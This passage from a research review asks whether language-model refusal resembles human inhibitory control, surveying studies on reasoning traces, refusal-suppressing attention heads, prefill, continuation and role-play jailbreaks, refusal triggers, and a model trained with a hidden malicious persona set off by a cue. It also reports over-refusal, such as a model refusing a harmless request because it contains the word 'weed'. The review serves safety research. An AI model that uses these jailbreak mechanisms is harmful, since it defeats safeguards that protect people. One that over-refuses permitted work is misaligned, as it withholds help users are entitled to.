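The 60 small requests were for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. The large requests were to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic as the small request. The table shows how often models gave the opinion. The last column comes from a separate run, where the rates for direct requests were within about two points of those shown.

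| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated request it was meant to refuse | After answering a related harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
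| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Depletion predicts that a model will comply more often after a refusal than when asked directly. This clearly happened only in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. In five other models, compliance was 12 to 31 percentage points lower after a refusal. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear change.

But the answer depends on the baseline, as MacLeod warned about experiments on inhibition in people. Five models complied with the small request more often after refusing an unrelated request than after a harmless question. This could look like depletion, but the comparison is unfair because only the harmless question shared a topic with the small request. Jordan points out that a harmless question on an unrelated topic would settle this, and the study lacks that condition.

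The small requests may also have involved little temptation. When models refused them, the stated reason was usually that the model would only be guessing, not that the request was wrong. Opus 5 also often answered part of the large request, so it had not always refused before giving an opinion. Jordan ran a smaller test with requests from public benchmarks, and most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. In that test, every model with at least 20 test items complied less often after refusing another request.

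Other evidence also suggests that refusals tend to encourage more refusals. Jordan cites a study of attacks over several turns in which the success rate was 54.7% overall but only 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. The gap is partly because models refuse the most obviously harmful requests first. Jordan also cites an experiment in which adding example refusals to the text made attacks less successful. The effect of examples seems to depend on the surrounding instructions, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that example exchanges made replies slightly safer on average when the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and less safe when it presented safety as a task.

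### A two-task test for models

No one appears to have published the full equivalent of the two-task experiment for language models. In it, a model would refuse several requests on unrelated topics and then receive a single new request. For comparison, neutral text of equal length would replace the earlier refusals. The user would ask for each thing once and accept the refusal, so that persistence could not affect the result.

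In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method that would provide the neutral text. They studied ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, in which users revealed what they wanted over several turns. To see how a model's earlier replies affected its final answer, they replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", repeated to match the original's length. This raised final scores by an average of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single "Acknowledged" raised them by 0.069, so the improvement came from removing what the model had said, not from shortening the text.

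A test of refusal could use two comparisons. The first would keep the earlier harmful requests and replace only the refusals, so any difference would come from the refusals themselves. The second would also replace the requests, using harmless questions and answers on equally unrelated topics, because a series of harmful requests could lead the model to treat the user as suspicious even if it had not refused any of them. The table shows what different explanations predict for the final request.

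| Explanation | After several refusals | After neutral text of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing uses up a resource | Refuses less often | No change |
| The model stays consistent with its earlier replies | Refuses more often | No change |
| Long text affects refusal | Refusal rate changes | Refusal rate changes by the same amount |

If the model refuses the final request about half the time when asked it at the start of a conversation, a d of 0.06 would mean a change of three percentage points, and a d of 0.62 would mean a change of 31. Detecting the smaller change would take over 4,000 conversations in each condition, which is far easier to run with a model than with people. Varying the number of earlier refusals, from one to perhaps 20, would show whether their effect builds up.

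If refusal did weaken, researchers would still need to find out what in the text caused it. Jordan suggests that for the Opus models, turning down an extreme request may make a modest one look reasonable by contrast. Researchers could test this by making the final request milder than the earlier ones in some conversations and more extreme in others. If contrast was the cause, refusal should weaken only when the final request is milder.

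## Does thinking first strengthen refusal?

Refusing ten requests doesn't use up any resource in a model. Thinking before it replies does give it more to draw on, because its reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer, becomes part of the text that its next words depend on.

If refusal is a form of inhibitory control, reasoning before replying should strengthen it, much as stopping to think can remind a drinker holding car keys that they could crash. A model could use its reasoning to state a rule it learned in training or read much earlier in the conversation, so that the rule is recent text when the model starts its reply.

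### Training a model to reason about rules

OpenAI based a training method on this idea. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many earlier safety failures to models having to reply immediately and having to infer the rules from examples instead of being taught them directly.

The method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Developers show it requests together with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and it writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by a reply. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and train the first model to produce the same reasoning and replies. This teaches the model both what the policy says and how to apply it. Finally, the developers train the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score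 its replies.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted adversarial requests far better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. Improving both is hard because the easiest way to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more of everything. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the thinking contributed.

Reasoning about rules also helps only if the model detects that a rule applies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, also trained with deliberative alignment, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the one that read like a routine calculation, after treating it as an engineering problem in its reasoning trace. The other request sounded slightly more suspicious, which led o3 to cite the weapons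 policy in its trace and refuse.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the reasoning about policy but changed what training rewards:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A fully helpful but unsafe answer earns 1 × 0 = 0, while a safe answer that is half as helpful earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a controlled comparison, training on this product made replies to ambiguous requests safer than training on refusals did. A model trained this way chooses between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal, which looks more like selecting a reply than stopping one.

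### Is it the thinking that helps?

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each model on the same 500 harmful requests, one to refuse immediately and the other to reason about detailed written rules first. They then used an attack that keeps rewording a request until the model accepts it. Against Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, the attack succeeded 84.0% of the time before training, 79.9% after training to reason about rules and 51.4% after training to refuse immediately. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 44.4%, 38.0% and 37.1%.

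Immediate refusal protected the models at least as well as reasoning about rules did, but made them much less helpful with harmless requests. Thinking may therefore help models more with telling harmful requests from harmless ones than with holding back. Training on short rules with worked examples led to better protection and more helpfulness than training on the detailed rules.

Jin and colleagues also gave untrained versions the detailed rules with each request and told them to reason about the rules. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 56% in Deepthought but rose from 44% to 78% in Llama, which had no training as a reasoning model. Telling a model to deliberate is evidently not enough to strengthen refusal if the model hasn't learned to deliberate well.

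Studies of other methods for training safety reasoning have reported large gains. On one benchmark, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) raised the share of attacks that a small Qwen3 model resisted from 84% to 100%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on safety reasoning they had written themselves, and an average of Qwen3-8B's rates of harmful replies and over-refusal fell from 19.6% to 4.5%. In the same study, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of a set of harmless requests after it was trained to refuse without reasoning.

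But reasoning does not reliably prevent over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a reasoning model with extra safety training. Both always refused when the text stated the harmful aim outright, but refused less reliably when they had to infer it from fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before that training. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained to deliberate over a safety policy refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

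Training on safety reasoning also leaves some of a model's earlier behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six chat models on the safety reasoning of other models, then sampled eight replies to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply produced a safe one more than half the time. When a reply was unsafe, the model's activations were also closer to those of the same model before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang then chose the one of the eight replies whose activations least resembled the earlier model's, which cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28–35% on three benchmarks.

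This suggests that a tendency to comply remains after safety training, as the inhibition hypothesis requires. But the model complied in these replies, so the result doesn't show that the tendency is also present, and held back, when the model refuses.

### Turning the thinking off

A more direct test compares the same model's replies with and without a reasoning trace. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Backfires* with four Qwen3 models that let users switch thinking on or off. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to harmful requests.

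| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8 billion | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 32 billion | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active at a time | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Thinking made all four models less safe, the opposite of what the inhibition hypothesis predicts. In many traces, the reasoning was mostly about how to do the task well and did not address whether to do it at all. Yan and colleagues also found what they call effort-minimising reasoning, such as looking for ways to confirm a first answer instead of checking it.

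To test whether this kind of reasoning was to blame, the researchers trained eight models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Harmful replies became more common in all eight when the solutions contained effort-minimising reasoning, but less common in five when they had edited that reasoning out. The solutions were about equally long in both cases, so the kind of reasoning the models learned mattered more than the amount they saw.

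Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar loss of safety in three models that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model, in this case the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models were much safer with thinking turned off. The team then trained six reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before starting a trace. After this training, an attack that rewords requests succeeded less than 4% of the time, down from 44–69%. The models became safer while thinking less about harmful requests, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so the earlier decision may not account for all of the improvement.

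### When is the outcome settled?

If a model deliberates about a request, its reasoning trace should be able to change its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open models write five traces for each of 1,946 requests, then five replies from each trace. They scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one trace always led to refusal and another always led to full compliance, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across both traces but 0 within each one. In all four models, scores varied much less within a trace than across traces, so the trace did affect the outcome.

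To find out where in the trace this happened, the team chose requests whose outcomes varied from trace to trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence alone often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome settled more gradually.

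Very similar opening sentences could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request about a crime, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the model opened by setting out to work out how someone might commit it, and 0 when it opened by describing someone asking it how to commit the crime. Treating the request as a problem to solve may encourage compliance, but another opening of that kind scored only 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model with the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have inherited these associations from it. This is hard to call deliberation, because the deciding sentence gives no reason for or against helping.

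Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse is often predictable even earlier. In four models, they trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time. The token itself barely helped predict the outcome.

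They then kept the beginning of a trace and sampled eight replies from it. If a share q of the replies are refusals, this formula measures how unsettled the outcome is:

variability = 4q(1 − q)

Variability equals 1 when half the replies are refusals and 0.19 when 95% are. After only the first fifth of the trace, average variability was already below 0.2 in all four models. Later parts of the traces often alternated between arguments for refusing and for complying, but about 74% of these shifts came when at least 95% of replies already had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

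The two studies are compatible. The outcome of most requests is clear by the time the trace has properly begun, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked requests where it wasn't for their sentence-by-sentence test. An early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since a plainly criminal request doesn't need much thought.

### The refusal cliff

A model could also move towards refusal in its trace and then fail to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for this with a probe that turns an activation, h, into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

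refusal score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Yin and colleagues trained the probe's parameters, w and b, on activations from the ends of 256 refusals and ordinary replies. They then used the probe to score every token of the traces that models wrote in response to harmful requests. In several models with poor safety records, including ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the trace. The team called this drop the refusal cliff. Cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

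To find the cause, the researchers tested the attention heads one at a time at the point where the score fell. A layer adds together the outputs of its heads, so they could keep one head's contribution, d, and set the others to zero:

head's score = w · d + b

A strongly negative score means the head moves the activation away from refusal. The team called the few heads with such scores refusal suppression heads. Disabling about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Retraining on just the 700 examples that showed the largest drops reduced harmful replies on one benchmark from about 32% to 3–5%, compared with 1–2.5% for the full set of about 40,000 examples.

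Under the inhibition hypothesis, refusal holds back a harmful answer, but here the model seems to suppress refusal itself. However, the probe has a single scale from ordinary replies to refusals, so a head that lowers the score could be suppressing refusal or supporting compliance.

Another limitation is that the probe may partly detect harm rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary replies came from harmless ones. The high score during the trace would then mean that the model still represented the request as harmful, not that it was about to refuse. Disabling the heads gives stronger evidence because it changed what the models wrote.

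Not all reasoning models show the cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and in such models the score sometimes rose at the end of the trace.

### Losing refusal at the first token

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal signal also drops at the start of the trace. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. While the models processed a harmful request, the signals in each pair were fairly similar. At the first output token, the signal stayed strong in the chat model but fell sharply in the reasoning model. The gap widened in all three pairs, by 20%, 100% and 189% of the average signal strength.

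The distilled models nearly always begin a trace with a word such as "Okay", even when they end up refusing. Replacing that word with one related to safety reduced harmful replies from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in another. The researchers then trained an artificial token for the same position, which reduced harmful replies to 4.8% and 2.2%. A token trained for the start of the prompt gave no protection. But the token at the start of the trace also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the first model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the second.

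Both teams studied distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, yet Yang and colleagues saw the refusal signal collapse at the point where Yin and colleagues saw it begin to rise. One team averaged the signal over all layers, while the other measured only the last. Because the curves differ so much, it is doubtful that either tracks a single intention to refuse. But interventions at the start and at the end of the reasoning trace both changed the models' answers, so refusal seems to be vulnerable at both points.

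One possible reason is that models learn to refuse at a particular place in the text. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B still has an empty space where its thinking trace would go. Yan and colleagues found attention heads that attend to this space when the model refuses, and disabling them weakened the refusal signal. With thinking on, one such head attended to a different token. A link between refusal and position would also help explain why inserting start-of-turn tokens can bring back refusal midway through a harmful answer.

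### Knowing and doing in other tasks

Models also fail to act on their own reasoning when nothing harmful is at stake. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit task, in which a player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from buttons with different average payouts. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the best one so far. In a standard strategy, the player adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far, larger for rarely pressed buttons, and picks the button with the highest total.

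The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to calculate these totals and act on them. Its written reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the right button 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. Writing out its reasoning did help the model explore more in another test, where it tried about 65% of the ten buttons with reasoning and 25% without it.

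Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a small grid to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated from its activations where it took itself to be, and from its past choices how much it valued each position. They could then calculate how far its moves fell short of its own apparent beliefs and values:

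gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs about the grid were less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid can't explain the improvement. However, the 0.47 figure is a rough estimate, because the values estimated before reasoning predicted only 29% of the model's moves, and guessing among four directions would predict 25%.

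A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the trace influenced the model's moves. The researchers gave the model part of a trace from a different decision, which had led to a different move. The model assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move from the borrowed trace and 13–17% to the one it had originally made. This model's actions therefore mostly follow the text of the trace, while Gemma 2's often did not.

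### Is this weakness of will?

Philosophers speak of weakness of will when people judge one action best and freely do another. A smoker who knows the risks but decides the pleasure is worth them is therefore not weak-willed.

Few of the failures in models clearly meet this standard. A distilled model's activations can represent harm without the model having concluded that it should refuse. The office agents that wrote down a rule and then broke it often gave the user's goal as their reason, which looks more like poor judgement than a failure to act on good judgement. The bandit player comes closest, because it wrote down which button its strategy favoured and then pressed another.

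Even there, the phrase doesn't explain much by suggesting a temptation. The smallest Gemma 2 model mostly repeated whichever button appeared most often in the text, even when that button paid badly, so copying explains its choices better than the temptation of a known payout. The 27-billion-parameter model played almost as well as the standard strategy once it had been made to try every button, so its difficulty was with choosing untried options, not with acting on what it knew.

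Training could also reduce the mismatch between reasoning and action. When Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward smaller Gemma 2 models for the results of their reasoning and choices together, the models earned more, and the smallest one tried more of the buttons. "Weakness of will" is a reasonable name for the mismatch, but it doesn't help predict when the mismatch will appear or that this training will shrink it. Okcu and colleagues are similarly cautious, using "belief" and "preference" only as labels for what they measured.

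### When thinking helps

Training seems to explain much of the difference between models. Ri and colleagues compared the usual outcome for each request with thinking on and off, and found that 70–97% of outcomes stayed the same. Where outcomes changed, thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. We might expect this if deliberative alignment had taught GPT-OSS-20B to look for rules in its reasoning trace, while the others had mainly learned to look for solutions. None of the four models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so thinking mostly changed their overall tendency to comply.

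A model can be unsafe even when its trace controls its answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reply was almost completely predictable once the trace was fixed, with a standard deviation of 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1. The trace also strongly influenced the distilled models' replies, but it often led them to comply. Where the trace has little influence, as in the bandit task, even correct reasoning can fail to affect the answer. Thinking should therefore strengthen refusal when a model has learned to bring safety rules into its trace and to act on what it writes there.

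Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so thinking may strengthen refusal more in larger models with more safety training. In the largest Qwen3 model that Yan and colleagues tested, thinking raised accuracy on difficult mathematics problems from 12% to 43% but also tripled the rate of harmful replies. If refusal drew on a general capacity for control that deliberation strengthens, the thinking that improved the model's mathematics should also have helped it refuse.

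## Which other explanations fit the failures?

Refusal does not behave much like a general capacity for control, and a model can fail to refuse for reasons that don't involve inhibition. It may have missed the harm in the request. It may have learned to refuse in response to certain words, and so answer when those words are missing. It may be continuing a text the way the text began. The context may have led it to stop acting as an assistant. Or its refusals may follow from what it is disposed to value, in which case it has no tendency to comply that it needs to inhibit.

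### Missing the harm

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of why safety training fails, describing two failure modes. The first is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to follow a request in an unusual format, and it answers because it never learned to refuse such requests. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a context can make the first two aims conflict with the third.

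Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on every one. In one check on competing objectives, instructions that discouraged refusing led GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests, while the reverse instructions did not, so the effect depended on what the instructions said and not just on the presence of extra rules.

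Only mismatched generalisation suggests that the model missed the harm, and even that is uncertain because Wei and colleagues saw only the models' replies. A model might recognise the harm in an unfamiliar format and still answer, because it had learned to refuse only in familiar formats.

In some failures, the model seems not to have recognized that the request was harmful. The best-disguised requests in the *HARC* experiments produced hardly any harmfulness signal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku began one harmful answer before it had worked out what the user was asking for. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found weaker support for this explanation in a small Qwen model. When Kwon started the model's replies with a noncommittal phrase, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. A probe for harm rated the refused request as more harmful than the answered one in 63–72% of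 pairs, depending on the layer. The length of the request and its number of alarming words did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%.

Role-play is harder to explain this way. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the average difference in activations between the two sets, first for plain requests (r) and then for the same requests inside a role-play prompt (d). This score shows how much of the original difference survives:

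score = (d · r) / (r · r)

If r is (3, 4) and role-play changes the difference to (3, 1.5), the score is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

For requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not in role-play, the score in later layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. When the models refused despite the role-play, the score before the reply was higher, at 0.26–0.30. Most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests therefore remained at the request, but little of it remained just before the reply. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harm and refusal separately.

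The score at the request may overstate how well the models recognised harm. A harmful request and its harmless partner contain some different words, so activations at those words would differ even if the model treated both requests as harmless. There is better evidence that the difference in activations fades just before the reply, because adding it back at that point restored refusal. With the best settings, this worked for every request, but Chowdhury and colleagues chose those settings using the same requests they tested.

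If refusal fails because the model doesn't recognize the harm, the harmfulness signal should be weak in those cases, and stating the harm plainly should restore refusal. The inhibitory-control explanation requires the signal to stay strong even when refusal fails.

### Refusing out of habit

Safety training usually pairs a whole harmful request with a refusal, and most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for help faking a customer testimonial, for example, also mentions making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models learn to associate refusal with these harmless parts too. They call such cues refusal triggers.

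To test this, they had another model remove the harm from the training requests while keeping everything else, and then rewrite the results in three steps, each further from the original wording. One model they trained was a version of Llama 3 whose refusals someone had already removed. Before the new training, it refused about 4% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful replies, it refused 71% of those versions and 45% of the rewrites furthest from the original wording. In a Llama 2 model trained with a related method, the rates were 67% and 32%.

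The researchers then replaced about 22,000 general examples of helpful replies with 248 that matched the triggers. In the Llama 3 model, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from almost 100% to 59%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from about 0–1% to 2–8%. Refusals of school maths problems also fell, from 96% to 1%. Maths problems share little wording with requests for help with crime, so triggers can hardly be the only reason the model had been refusing them.

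In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) created triggers deliberately. They trained a Llama base model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a reply explaining what was wrong with the request. They added a stock refusal statement to a reply only if the request contained one chosen word, as about 51 did. When the word was "shoot", the model later answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about photography. Models trained with a different chosen word answered 88–90% of the same requests. The other four words had smaller effects, in two cases a difference of only two or three requests out of 50.

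These experiments show that wording can cause refusal, but not how much it matters compared with harm. Kwon compared the two in a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 120 requests of each kind. The harm score comes from a probe and runs from 0 to 1.

| Request | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
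| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

Harm mattered most, since the model refused every harmful request whatever the wording. Alarming words alone raised refusal of harmless requests from 8% to 59%. Kwon calls this increase an upper bound, because the two sets of harmless requests came from different collections and may have differed in other ways. The harmful requests all came from one collection, so comparing them with and without alarming words is fairer, but the words could not raise a refusal rate that was already 100%. In SmolLM2, a model that refuses less often, removing the alarming words lowered refusal of harmful requests only from 66% to 59%.

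Over-refusal can also distort measurements inside a model. Kwon at first found that the directions for harm and refusal were almost unrelated and concluded that refusal depended on something other than harm, but later withdrew this conclusion because the measurement had included many harmless requests that the model refused for their wording.

Habit explains over-refusal well, but it explains less well why persuasion can get a model to comply, since the harmful request can stay the same word for word while only the text around it changes. Habit also does not rule out inhibition, since stopping can itself become a reflex. If refusal is a habit set off by wording, rewording a request should change how often the model refuses even when the harm stays the same, but it should make little difference if refusal is a response to the harm itself.

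### Continuing what has begun

A model might continue a harmful answer because it tends to continue any kind of text it has started. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that in two Llama base models, both refusals and harmful answers became much more predictable after the first few tokens. Wei and colleagues had earlier made a similar point in discussing competing objectives, saying that pretraining favours continuing a reply over suddenly reversing it.

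Kwon tested whether this pull depends on safety training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model refused 100% of harmful requests, but only 3% when Kwon supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Kwon then blocked attention from the next few tokens of the reply to the supplied words. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the text. The table shows how often the replies contained harmful content, in the chat model and in two base models without safety training.

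| Model | Nothing blocked | Attention to supplied words blocked | Other attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, 1.5 billion parameters | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Base model, 1.5 billion | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Base model, 7 billion | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The supplied words had about the same effect on all three models. If the base models had no trained refusal to overcome, the attack on the chat model may also have worked mainly by giving the model text to continue, rather than by overriding inhibitory control.

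One difference between the models was that, when Kwon blocked attention to the supplied words, the share of the freed probability that went to words that begin a refusal was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. Kwon interprets this as a small tendency to refuse that safety training added, but could not tell whether a suppressed refusal was returning or refusal was just the next most likely reply. Even with the attention blocked, the chat model refused only 24% of the time.

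Kwon worked alone and mostly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Blocking attention did not clearly bring back refusals in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Base models are also an imperfect control, because older ones, including a Qwen model, already refused some harmful requests in tests.

A model's tendency to continue text may also compete with a tendency to refuse. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that adds text prompting the model to continue. In two chat models with 7 billion parameters, they found a few attention heads that favoured refusal and others that favoured continuation. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 58% of the time. Strengthening three of the refusal heads cut this to 16%, and strengthening three of the continuation heads raised it to 92%.

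This looks like a contest, which continuation alone would not produce, but it does not show that the safety heads suppress the harmful answer.

Continuation also poorly explains failures in which nobody has started the reply for the model. A persuasive message changes the text before the reply, but the model still has to generate the first word itself. Once a reply has begun, continuation predicts that a refusal should be as hard to abandon as a harmful answer, whereas inhibition predicts that the refusal should be easier to abandon.

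### Leaving the assistant role

Base models can write as almost any character, and later training teaches them to write as a helpful and harmless assistant. If refusing is part of that character, a context that leads the model to write as a different character could end the refusals without overriding any inhibitory control.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, building on a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and others that found directions for character traits. They had each model answer questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's usual self to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The further an activation lies along this direction, the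 more the model is acting as its usual self.

They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. This fits the idea that salient cues strongly influence models, although here the cues affect which character the model adopts.

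Drift made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. Across the three models, a role's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39–0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, c. If u is the axis with length 1 and an activation x falls below the minimum, they raise it to exactly c:

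x + (c − x · u)u

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), x is (−1, 2) and c is 3. The activation x has position 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 along u. To raise this to c, they add 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), which gives (0.2, 3.6). In the two models they tested, the method cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

Steering models towards the assistant character also made them safer, but it raised refusals only slightly in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked in role-play how to disrupt a business that damages the environment, one model suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. A return to a helpful and harmless character would produce such answers, while inhibition by itself would only block harmful ones.

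Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, examined a different direction, which they found by instructing models to act as a compliant character. Adding it to a Llama model's activations cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, though only 42% of the replies were clear cases of compliance and 56% were incoherent or only partly harmful. Removing the direction at the layer where it was added restored refusal to 96.8%, but this simply undid the change. Removing a random direction instead left refusal at 1.6%. Removing the original direction two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusal to 85.9%.

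Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but that the compliant character keeps the model from expressing it. Their direction, taken from instructions to comply, was almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarity of about 0.1), so becoming compliant and ceasing to act like the assistant are different changes. But the direction may represent a tendency to comply more than a character, in which case the result would fit competition between replies just as well.

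Training can give a model a second character that usually stays hidden. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two models to act maliciously when a particular cue appeared in the user's message and normally otherwise. They also found that models trained towards a malicious character became easier to lead into harmful replies with prompts that suited that character. But the researchers gave these models a malicious character on purpose, and an ordinary chat model may not have one.

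The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues is evidence against character as the main cause. They split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and instructions about how to respond. On average across four models, adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The personas were professionals, such as analysts, so a more sinister character might have had a larger effect. Compliance may also have had less room to rise once the other two parts were in place.

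Playing a character can nevertheless weaken a refusal after it has started. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes models that began to refuse, then returned to their role and answered. In one of its tests, role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when researchers strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. The persona opposed the refusal direction only in models that do not use the transformer design, so the result may not apply to most chat models, which do use it.

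If a change of character causes a failure, the model should also differ in other ways, such as how it describes itself and answers harmless questions. Returning it to the assistant role should also make its replies safe without strengthening refusal. The inhibition account predicts neither effect.

### Having no urge to resist

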